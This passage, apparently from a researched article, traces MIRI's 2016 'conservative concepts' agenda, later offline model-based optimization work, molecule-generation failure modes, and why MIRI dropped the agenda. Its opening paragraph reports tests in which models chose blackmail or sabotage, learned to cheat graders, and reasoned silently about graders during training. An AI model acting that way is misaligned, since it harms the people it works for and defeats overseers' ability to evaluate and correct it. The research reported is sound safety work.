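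They also did not test their methods against a flawed grader. The improvement persisted through further reinforcement learning, but that experiment used tasks meant to teach harmlessness. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.5 never chose blackmail or sabotage in these tests. But Højmark and colleagues report that in Claude Fable 5, a later model, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

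## Later machine-learning research on designing objects from examples

MIRI's original task, in which a system looks at some objects and then makes another, reappeared in a branch of machine learning called offline model-based optimization. There, a program receives a fixed set of designs, each with a measured score, and has to propose a better one without further tests. Engineers want such programs when tests are expensive or dangerous, as with new proteins or aircraft.

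In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021), Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues proposed a method that later studies still use for comparison. They cite no work by MIRI and seem to have arrived at the problem independently, but they cite the paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy that contains the misclassified panda Taylor described.

### From a good model to a bad design

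A simple case shows how the search fails. Suppose a manufacturer has tested screwdriver handles 1, 2 and 3 centimetres thick, and they scored 7, 12 and 15 for how well people could turn them. The true score of a handle x centimetres thick is 8x − x², but the manufacturer doesn't know this. A program then looks for a better handle in three steps:

1. It fits a model to the three results. The best straight line is about 4x + 3.3, which is never wrong by more than 0.7 on the tested handles.
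2. It starts from the best tested handle and repeatedly changes the thickness in the direction that raises the predicted score, a method called gradient ascent. If each change is a quarter of the line's slope, the handle grows by 1 centimetre per step.
3. It stops after a fixed number of steps, say five, and proposes the result.

The first step leads to a handle 4 centimetres thick, which is the best possible thickness and has a true score of 16. After that, the true score falls while the predicted score keeps rising. The program proposes a handle 8 centimetres thick, with a predicted score of 35.3 and a true score of 0.

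Trabucco and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments. With an ordinary model, the designs were good if the search stopped after the right number of steps, but soon got worse if it continued. Finding the right number requires testing designs along the way, which the program can't do. The danger is greater for designs with many measurements, because the workable designs may occupy only a thin region of the possible ones.

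### Conservative objective models

Their solution is to run the search during training and lower the predicted scores of whatever it finds. Starting from the examples, the program takes 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current version of the model. It then adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = ½ E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α (E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)]),

and repeats. Here f̂(x) is the predicted score of design x, y is its measured score, E_D is an average over the examples, and E_μ is an average over the designs that the search found. The first term makes the model accurate on the examples. The second makes it lower the scores of the designs the search found and raise those of the examples, since otherwise it might come to underrate ordinary designs too. The number α determines how much this second term matters.

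In the handle example, with searches of five steps and α = 1, training reduces the slope of the line from 4 to about 1.4. A search from 3 centimetres now takes smaller steps and ends at about 4.7 centimetres. The model predicts a score of 15.1 there. The true score is 15.5, slightly better than that of any tested handle. With α = 10, the search would move only a quarter of a centimetre.

The value of α therefore determines how far the search can go beyond the examples, which the definition of a conservative concept also left open. Trabucco and colleagues warned that if α is too large, the search can't leave the examples, which amounts to a minimal concept. They found α hard to choose for each task, so they instead limited how far the average predicted score of the new designs could exceed that of the examples. After they rescaled the scores, one limit worked for all their tasks with continuous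 measurements and another for all those with discrete ones.

They also proved that, under some simplifying assumptions and with a large enough α, the model does not on average overrate the designs its search finds, though it may still overrate some of them. The result covers only searches about as long as those used in training. In the handle example, a search of fifteen steps instead of five would again go past 8 centimetres. The neural networks in their experiments were less fragile than the line in this example, and results changed little when they varied the number of steps.

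### Results in 2021 and since

Trabucco and colleagues tried the method on seven tasks. Four involved designs described by continuous values: the composition of a superconductor, the body shapes of two simulated robots, and the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a hopping robot. The other three involved designing a fluorescent protein and two kinds of genetic sequence. Each method proposed 128 designs per task and was scored on its best one. Conservative models averaged 0.985 across the tasks, compared with 0.852 for the next best method, gradient ascent on the average of several ordinary models.

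The lead was much smaller for the median design, which scored 0.590 against 0.574 for the closest competitor. For the hopping robot, the conservative model's median proposal scored 0.375, although the examples included a controller that scored 1.0. The method was good at including a strong design among its 128 proposals, but a typical proposal could be much worse than the best example.

The same four researchers also built the field's standard set of tasks. In *Design-Bench* (2022), they noted that simple methods, including plain gradient ascent, did comparatively well. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, compared 25 methods on five of these tasks, again scoring each method by the best of its 128 designs. The table shows some of their results. A score of 0 matches the worst design in the full dataset, and a score of 1 matches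 the best. The methods see only part of this dataset.

| Task | Best example | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative models | Qian and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot body | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.460 | 0.535 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.674 |

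Conservatism made a large difference for the ant robot, where even the best of plain gradient ascent's 128 designs was far worse than the best example. On the last three tasks, plain gradient ascent did at least as well as conservative models. Averaged over the five tasks, conservative models ranked 10.3 out of 25 and plain gradient ascent 12.0. The new method ranked 3.1. The runner-up, at 4.8, learns to put designs in the right order instead of predicting their exact scores, because the order matters more.

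The benchmark itself is weak, however. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out that the DNA tasks allow so few designs that simple methods do well. There are only 65,536 DNA sequences of eight letters, and the examples already include about half of them. Kim, Gu and colleagues also note that the superconductor task scores proposals with a learned model, so a method might get a high score by exploiting the model's errors.

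The method that ranked first stays close to the examples in a different way. It arranges them into sequences of 64, in which each design is usually similar to the one before and tends to be an improvement. Ten models predict the direction of improvement, and the method relies less on their predictions where they disagree. It then trains a diffusion model on the sequences. To propose designs, it gives the diffusion model the first half of one of these sequences, and the model continues it towards a score 1.3 times that of the best example (1.5 times for one task). The steps resemble earlier improvements, a little like those of a conservative plan, but the target score is higher than any in the data.

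Other recent work tries to account for uncertainty in the model's predictions. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) proposes predicting a range of possible scores for each design and searching for the design with the highest lower bound. According to *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026), most research has used some kind of conservative strategy, and unreliable predictions far from the data remain the main difficulty.

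### Why an accurate model may not be enough

Qian and colleagues also discuss theorems by other researchers showing that a system can learn a function well and still be unable to optimize it from examples. Balkanski and Singer made the difference between labelling objects and making them precise by constructing a family of bowl-shaped functions with values between 0 and 1. A program can learn any of these functions with a small average error from a reasonable number of random examples. If it can also test points of its choice, it can quickly find the lowest one. But with only a reasonable number of random examples, no program can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than ½ above the minimum. The position of the minimum depends on details that the examples don't show and that hardly affect the function elsewhere.

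Qian and colleagues proved that it is enough for the model to be accurate along the path that the search takes. Suppose a search takes T steps down a bowl-shaped function whose slope is never steeper than G, and no two points are more than D apart. If the model's slope is wrong by at most ζ at every point the search visits, a standard form of gradient descent with a suitable step size ends no more than

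(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

above the minimum. Taking more steps shrinks the first term but not the second. With D = 10 and ζ = 0.01, for example, the second term is 0.1 however long the search runs.

This supports the idea behind conservative objective models, which correct the learned model where the search is likely to go. But the search path depends on the learned model, and nobody can measure ζ without testing designs along that path. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem only motivates their practical method, which does not check the theorem's conditions. A system that searches more widely also needs a model that is accurate in more places.

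### Molecules that please only one model

Chemists use similar programs to look for new drugs. A generator proposes molecules, and a model trained on laboratory results predicts how likely each one is to act on a chosen protein. In "On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization" (2019), Renz and colleagues tested whether generators exploit quirks of the predictive model. In "Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules" (2022), Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto reproduced the experiment and disputed its interpretation.

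Renz and colleagues split each of three datasets into halves with the same proportion of active molecules, then trained three classifiers:

- The optimization model learned from the first half, and the generators tried to maximize its score.
- The model control learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score for a molecule was the share of trees that predicted the molecule was active. Since all three classifiers had learned to predict the same property, Renz and colleagues expected a molecule that scored high on one to score high on the others.

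During the search, the optimization score rose while the two control scores levelled off much lower, and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting features specific to one model or its training data. They recommended stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. Langevin and colleagues pointed out that this requires setting aside a large part of the data for the control scores, which makes the optimization model worse.

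Langevin and colleagues then found that the three models gave different scores to ordinary molecules that none of them had trained on. In the dataset for a protein called EGFR, the molecules that the optimization model rated highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 with the data control. This initial difference was large enough to explain the gap that appeared during the search. The datasets had only 667 to 842 molecules each, with as few as 40 active ones, so the models had little to learn from.

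Langevin and colleagues also built two tasks in which the models agreed on ordinary molecules, and the gap almost disappeared in those tasks. However, they started the generators from molecules similar to the training data, which Renz and colleagues had not done, so it is unclear how much each change helped. They accepted that generators might still exploit quirks in other cases.

Choosing the highest-scoring molecules tends to favour those that the model overrates, whether the fault lies in the generator or the model. The distinction therefore makes little difference to a chemist who wants a working drug.

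Langevin and colleagues also found, more relevantly to conservative concepts, that one generator still produced molecules that were useless as drugs, such as long chains with bonds between sulphur atoms, even when all three models agreed. The models had learned to predict activity against one protein. As in the toxic sandwich problem, nothing in the task required them to learn the other properties that mattered, such as whether a molecule was stable or whether a chemist could make it. Comparing models helps when only one of them makes an error, but it can't reveal a requirement that all of them leave out.

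Later reviews still describe these difficulties. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* warns that generators may exploit unintended biases in the scoring function. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* lists a mismatch between the learned score and the real biological goal among the persistent failures of molecular design.

### A better screwdriver or an average one

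Researchers in offline optimization want a design better than any example, while Taylor and colleagues wanted a "pretty average" screwdriver. In the handle example, a thickness of 4 centimetres, outside the tested range, suits the first aim, and one near 2 suits the second. Kim and colleagues encourage researchers to measure novelty, which they define as the average distance from each proposed design to the nearest example. They treat higher novelty as better, so an average screwdriver would score badly.

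The examples are also labeled differently. A measured score shows which designs are better, so it gives a search a direction. The agenda's screwdrivers and other objects had only yes-or-no labels. If a program treated these labels as scores of 1 and 0, the search would move away from spoons and pens, but it might not reach a better screwdriver or even an ordinary one.

A failed design in offline optimization usually just wastes an experiment, and the usual scoring reflects this. A method can propose 127 useless designs and still do well if the 128th is excellent. For the hopping robot, plain gradient ascent's best design scored 1.035 on average, while its median design scored 0.092. A system that made one superb burrito and 127 poisonous ones would also do well by this measure, but it would fall far short of the standard set by the 2016 agenda.

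The searches are also weak compared with those that worried MIRI. The search with a conservative objective model takes 50 steps of gradient ascent from a known design, and the model's training uses the same kind of search. A more capable system could search differently and find designs whose scores were never lowered during training. The field's tools are also changing. *Training Diffusion Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2026) explores using language models to find designs.

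The agenda's diagnosis applies well to later machine learning. The ant robot shows that the agenda's naive approach can fail with existing models and a short search, and the theorems show that improving a model's average accuracy does not necessarily prevent this failure. Conservative training, which lowers the scores of whatever a search finds, is also useful because it avoids the agenda's problem of getting people to label strange objects. However, it lowers the scores whether or not the designs are good, so it will sometimes rule out a good one.

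The guarantees apply less well to the conservative concepts problem, because they concern averages and particular searches. Conservative training also doesn't teach a system which small differences matter, such as a trace of poison in a burrito.

Kim and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, end their review by connecting the field to AI safety. They suggest that its conservative methods could help developers train language models with learned rewards, which are also uncertain and open to exploitation. They add that such exploitation could be catastrophic in a superhuman system. The review proposes this use of conservative methods as a research direction and does not test it.

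## Why almost no work continued under the name

The research on offline optimization never used MIRI's term, and hardly anyone else did after the 2016 agenda appeared. MIRI had announced a programme involving half its research team, but the programme was nearly over within a year. Jessica Taylor, who led it, published her reasons for leaving the agenda. They explain much of what happened to conservative concepts, although she did not discuss that topic by name.

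### What people wrote after July 2016

Taylor presented the agenda at a conference in 2016. In the version MIRI published the following February, she called conservative concepts "an initial idea" for dealing with edge cases and devoted the technical part of the talk to a different topic, inductive ambiguity. Stuart Armstrong's post about the radioactive burrito appeared in 2017, but it criticized the measure of unnaturalness that Taylor had proposed in 2015, before the agenda existed. The 2018 post on open-category classification quoted Yudkowsky on conservative boundaries and proposed a loss function that penalizes wide categories. No later work seems to have offered a new definition of a conservative concept or a new method for learning one.

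Surveys of the field did not cover the topic. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) compared several organizations' research agendas and grouped the recurring problems into seven clusters. They placed informed oversight, a topic from the 2016 agenda (which they called "MIRI-ML"), in a cluster about making AI decisions understandable, but their descriptions of the clusters do not mention conservative concepts. The omission is weak evidence of how important they thought the topic was, because the clusters included only problems that appeared in more than one agenda, and no other organization had a comparable entry.

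In 2020 the philosopher S. Matthew Liao included the agenda in his edited book *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The agenda's abstract still described the aim as highlighting topics that "appear tractable today", as Taylor and colleagues had put it in 2016, although Taylor had stopped believing this about much of the agenda by 2017. Yudkowsky evidently still wanted the property, since in 2022 he listed conservatism among the principles for corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it or shut it down.

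The word also survived as a label on the AI Alignment Forum, where the *Conservatism (AI)* page is a stub that lists seven posts from 2018 to 2022. Three are by Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modelled on the brain. Two are by Michael Cohen, who later co-wrote the paper on pessimistic imitators. Alex Turner wrote one on "conservative agency", which belongs with impact measures because it concerns agents that complete a task without giving up the ability to pursue other goals. The seventh is about philosophical caution in alignment research itself.

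The posts mostly use "conservatism" to mean cautious action, a related but different idea. In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, Byrnes imagined a personal assistant called Ahmed who sometimes feels confused or torn about what to do. Byrnes would want Ahmed to do only what Ahmed considers clearly good in every respect, or to stop and ask. This works when Ahmed has doubts. But if he had learned a concept of "sandwich" that ignored size, and thought a two-millimetre sandwich was a fine lunch, he would feel no conflict and would not ask. Yudkowsky wanted a narrow concept partly for such cases, in which the learner does not know that it has misunderstood.

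### How MIRI's work on the agenda ended

In August 2016 MIRI (2016) repeated that half of its research team would focus on the new agenda. It held three workshops on the agenda that year, and in September it hired Ryan Carey to assist Taylor. MIRI's *2016 in Review* (2017) nevertheless reported less progress than expected, both because the investigations were still very preliminary and because the researchers had spent much of the second half of the year writing up results and proposals. Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, considered the time spent on writing one of MIRI's main mistakes of 2016.

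MIRI also scored its progress each year, from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and predicted the next year's scores. The table shows the figures from MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017). MIRI classified most research on the 2016 agenda under the last two areas.

| Research area | 2016, predicted | 2016, achieved | 2017, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 2 |
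| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (reasoning about more capable systems) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 | 1 |

These are MIRI's judgements of its own work, and they account for the hours it planned to spend on each area, so a low prediction may partly reflect little planned effort. Still, MIRI's staff judged at the time that the older agenda had met or beaten its predictions in every area, while both areas that included the new agenda had fallen short.

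According to the same strategy document, MIRI's senior staff had come to think that AGI might arrive sooner than they had believed, and that they should therefore pay more attention to scenarios in which it shared features with existing machine learning. The 2016 agenda was about such scenarios, so more work on it might have been expected. But MIRI decided to spend the year on exploratory research that it would not publish, at least until late 2017, because it was unsure whether the results would also help people build AGI faster. By then, Taylor was working with two colleagues on another problem, the possibility that idealized prediction methods such as Solomonoff induction give rise to misaligned subagents.

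MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire had left. They were two of the three researchers MIRI had assigned to the programme in May 2016; the third was Andrew Critch. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) confirmed that the organization had reduced its focus on the agenda during 2017. MIRI still regarded the problems as highly important and said that it regularly returned to them, but it had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The review scores progress for only three areas (decision theory, embedded world-models and robust delegation) and adds subsystem alignment as a new, unscored category. Error tolerance and value specification no longer appear as separate areas.

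*2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, an outside review that assesses organizations for donors, notes that MIRI announced a partial turn towards machine learning in 2016. The reviewer had considered this a mistake, but judged from MIRI's published research that the change had been smaller than it sounded, since most of the work was still on the foundations of reasoning and decision-making.

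A lack of money does not explain the decline. MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. It spent just under $2.1 million, below its central estimate of $2.25 million. The largest reason for the difference was that researchers on the 2016 agenda had moved to other projects.

### Taylor's explanation

Taylor gave her own account in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017; AAMLS abbreviates the agenda's title). She reported concrete work on one of the eight topics, inductive ambiguity, which she and Carey had described in several posts. Looking back, she thought this line of work was probably a dead end, though she was not highly confident. She and others had also thought about many of the remaining problems, which they now understood slightly better but still vaguely, and had made no concrete progress towards solutions.

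Her main explanation was that the problems were very difficult and that she had chosen them badly. She had included a problem if it seemed important and plausibly solvable. The argument that it was solvable usually combined an existing method that didn't quite work with a vague intuition that something better was possible, for instance because people manage it. By comparison, researchers who worked on logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has proved or refuted) had a strong sense that a solution should exist, and even some idea of its form. In 2016 MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found one, called logical induction.

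Conservative concepts fit this description well, though applying it to them is an inference. The method that didn't quite work was to make whatever a classifier scores highest. The intuition that something better was possible came from the fact that people can look at five burritos and make an ordinary sixth. But researchers can learn very little from a cook's success about what procedure a machine should follow, especially since a cook also knows about food, poison and why people eat. Taylor concluded that a strong intuition is a better guide to what to work on. Even a wrong one has some definite model behind it, which researchers can test.

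It was also unclear what a solution would look like. Taylor, who prefers theoretical work to experiments, found that most of the agenda's problems lacked a clear mathematical standard for judging an answer. She gave the example of environmental goals, a problem she doubted had any recognizable mathematical statement.

This criticism applies only partly to conservative concepts. Taylor had formalized the topic in 2015, with a definition of unnaturalness and a short proof that it limits the expected cost. But she lacked a standard for deciding which departures from the examples are harmless, and the agenda left that to intuition. A mathematician could therefore prove things about a proposed measure, but not that it was the right one.

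Taylor had also come to believe that essential safety problems were philosophically as well as mathematically hard. She meant that researchers could not simply formalize their current ideas, because the ideas themselves were confused. When she tried to imagine a proof that a solution would work, she could not picture its premises or conclusion. She thought this was especially true of three problems. One of them, environmental goals, is also part of the burrito problem, since a safe concept has to be about objects and not images. The agenda's doubt about whether conservative concepts are a natural kind is philosophical in the same way.

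She added that the agenda tried to solve the whole alignment problem given powerful learning systems, so its topics exposed the hardest parts. This seems less true of conservative concepts, which Yudkowsky had proposed as one of several safeguards.

Finally, Taylor kept finding other things that seemed better to work on. She listed logical induction around September 2016, the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky in November and December, the misaligned-subagents problem in January and February 2017, and questions of strategy and social epistemology until April. (The statement gives the last two dates as 2016, evidently by mistake.) The list starts in the second month after the agenda's release and covers every month until April except October. Taylor officially led the programme throughout. She acknowledged that this had made the official story somewhat misleading, but thought her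 choices had mostly been right.

She still recommended the agenda to people new to the field, as a list of problems to think about and an example of a useful way of thinking. But she had become sceptical of research agendas in general, including MIRI's older one and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", because each either contained "impossible" problems or ignored large parts of AI safety.

### MIRI's later changes of direction

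MIRI's next research programme moved further from the agenda's assumptions. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described a search for entirely new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. He thought a system built on principles similar to those of existing systems would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made great progress on its robustness. Someone who held this view had little reason to work on conservative concepts for neural networks, since giving a network a well-behaved concept of a burrito would not make it less opaque.

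Soares did not give up the goal of a task-directed system. He hoped the new research might eventually help with the whole list of basic alignment problems, by which he meant the requirements for getting AGI to carry out limited tasks. He also described MIRI's purpose as "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Clarifying what makes a concept conservative would seem to fit that purpose. But the ideas Soares said he was still confused about were more basic, such as what it means to optimize something or to aim an optimizer at a target.

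MIRI had increasingly withheld its results since early 2017, and by 2018 it kept them private by default, so its researchers may have done work on conservative concepts that nobody outside has seen, though probably not much. In an online discussion in the summer of 2020, a MIRI staff member wrote that researchers still looked at the agenda's problems periodically but mostly had not found them tractable enough to focus on heavily.

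The new programme did not last either. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the part he had been most excited about had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the organization's top priority was now public communication and policy, though it still supported some technical research. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated its Agent Foundations team as part of this change, which ended the research programme that had outlasted the 2016 agenda.

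MIRI turned away from the agenda in 2017, so the decisions of 2020 and 2024 came too late to have caused the decline, but they help explain why MIRI never returned to it.

### Which explanation fits best

A participant in the 2020 discussion suggested that MIRI never did much work on the agenda because the key researchers left. The staff member agreed and added the point about tractability. The agenda depended on a few people. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, an online question session in October 2016, Soares described it as the view that Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch brought with them when they joined, rather than a shift in the organization's strategy. Of those who remained, only Yudkowsky had the same stake in it.

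The programme was already nearly idle when Taylor and LaVictoire left in the middle of 2017, so their departure was probably not the main reason so little work continued. Taylor had been working mostly on other things since September 2016. MIRI also gained four full-time researchers by July 2017 and had a record year for donations, so it could have put new people on the agenda if its leaders had thought the problems tractable.

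Their pessimism was about the agenda as a whole, though, so it is weak evidence about conservative concepts. Taylor and colleagues gave the topic about one page of the 2016 paper. The programme had three researchers, later joined by an assistant, and Taylor reported concrete results only on inductive ambiguity. There is no public sign that anyone at MIRI tried the agenda's practical proposal for conservative concepts, which was to combine dimensionality reduction with anomaly detection. If nobody worked on the topic, the lack of results doesn't show that it was too hard. Taylor's preference for theory may also have counted against a proposal that required experiments.

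The lack of a sharp definition is a better explanation of why nobody outside MIRI took the topic up. Someone who invented a new method for learning narrow concepts had no agreed way to show that it beat an old one. Work on impact measures continued even though researchers didn't agree on what counts as a side effect either. Everitt and colleagues noted that negative side effects appeared in the agendas of both OpenAI and DeepMind. DeepMind's version was a set of small grid games, including one where an agent can push a box into a corner and never get it out. A researcher could run a new method on that game and see whether it left the box in a corner. Conservative concepts had only thought experiments about burritos and screwdrivers. It seems that a topic can do without a precise definition if it has a test that people accept as a rough substitute.

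The agenda's position between two research communities probably made this worse. The MIRI staff member said it assumed that advanced AI might develop from existing machine learning, or at least that machine-learning ideas would help people understand alignment, but also that aligning advanced AI would take deep new insights into intelligence. As a result, the agenda was less practical for experimenters than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Taylor found it less satisfying for people who proved theorems than MIRI's older agenda.

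Christiano's argument that a well-rewarded learner would work out how to be careful may also have discouraged people from working on the topic. It would have appealed most to researchers who expected to train AI systems with human feedback, and those researchers had the skills to do experiments on conservative concepts. But there is little direct evidence that anyone dropped the topic for this reason. Taylor spent two months thinking about why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed, and did not list Christiano's argument among her reasons for stopping. MIRI's leaders took the opposite view from Christiano's in 2018, when they decided that systems trained in the usual way would be too opaque to trust with much.

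Other researchers also did similar work under other names. Examples are conservative objective models, penalties that keep a language model close to a base model, and Cohen's pessimistic agents. Trabucco and colleagues published conservative objective models in 2021 and seem to have developed them without knowing of MIRI's problem, so such work can't explain why MIRI had stopped four years earlier. It more convincingly explains why nobody revived the name afterwards. By 2022, a researcher who wanted a program to propose sensible objects from a fixed set of examples could find standard tasks, published scores and rival methods under "offline optimization", but only one page of an agenda, an Arbital article and a few posts about burritos under "conservative concepts".
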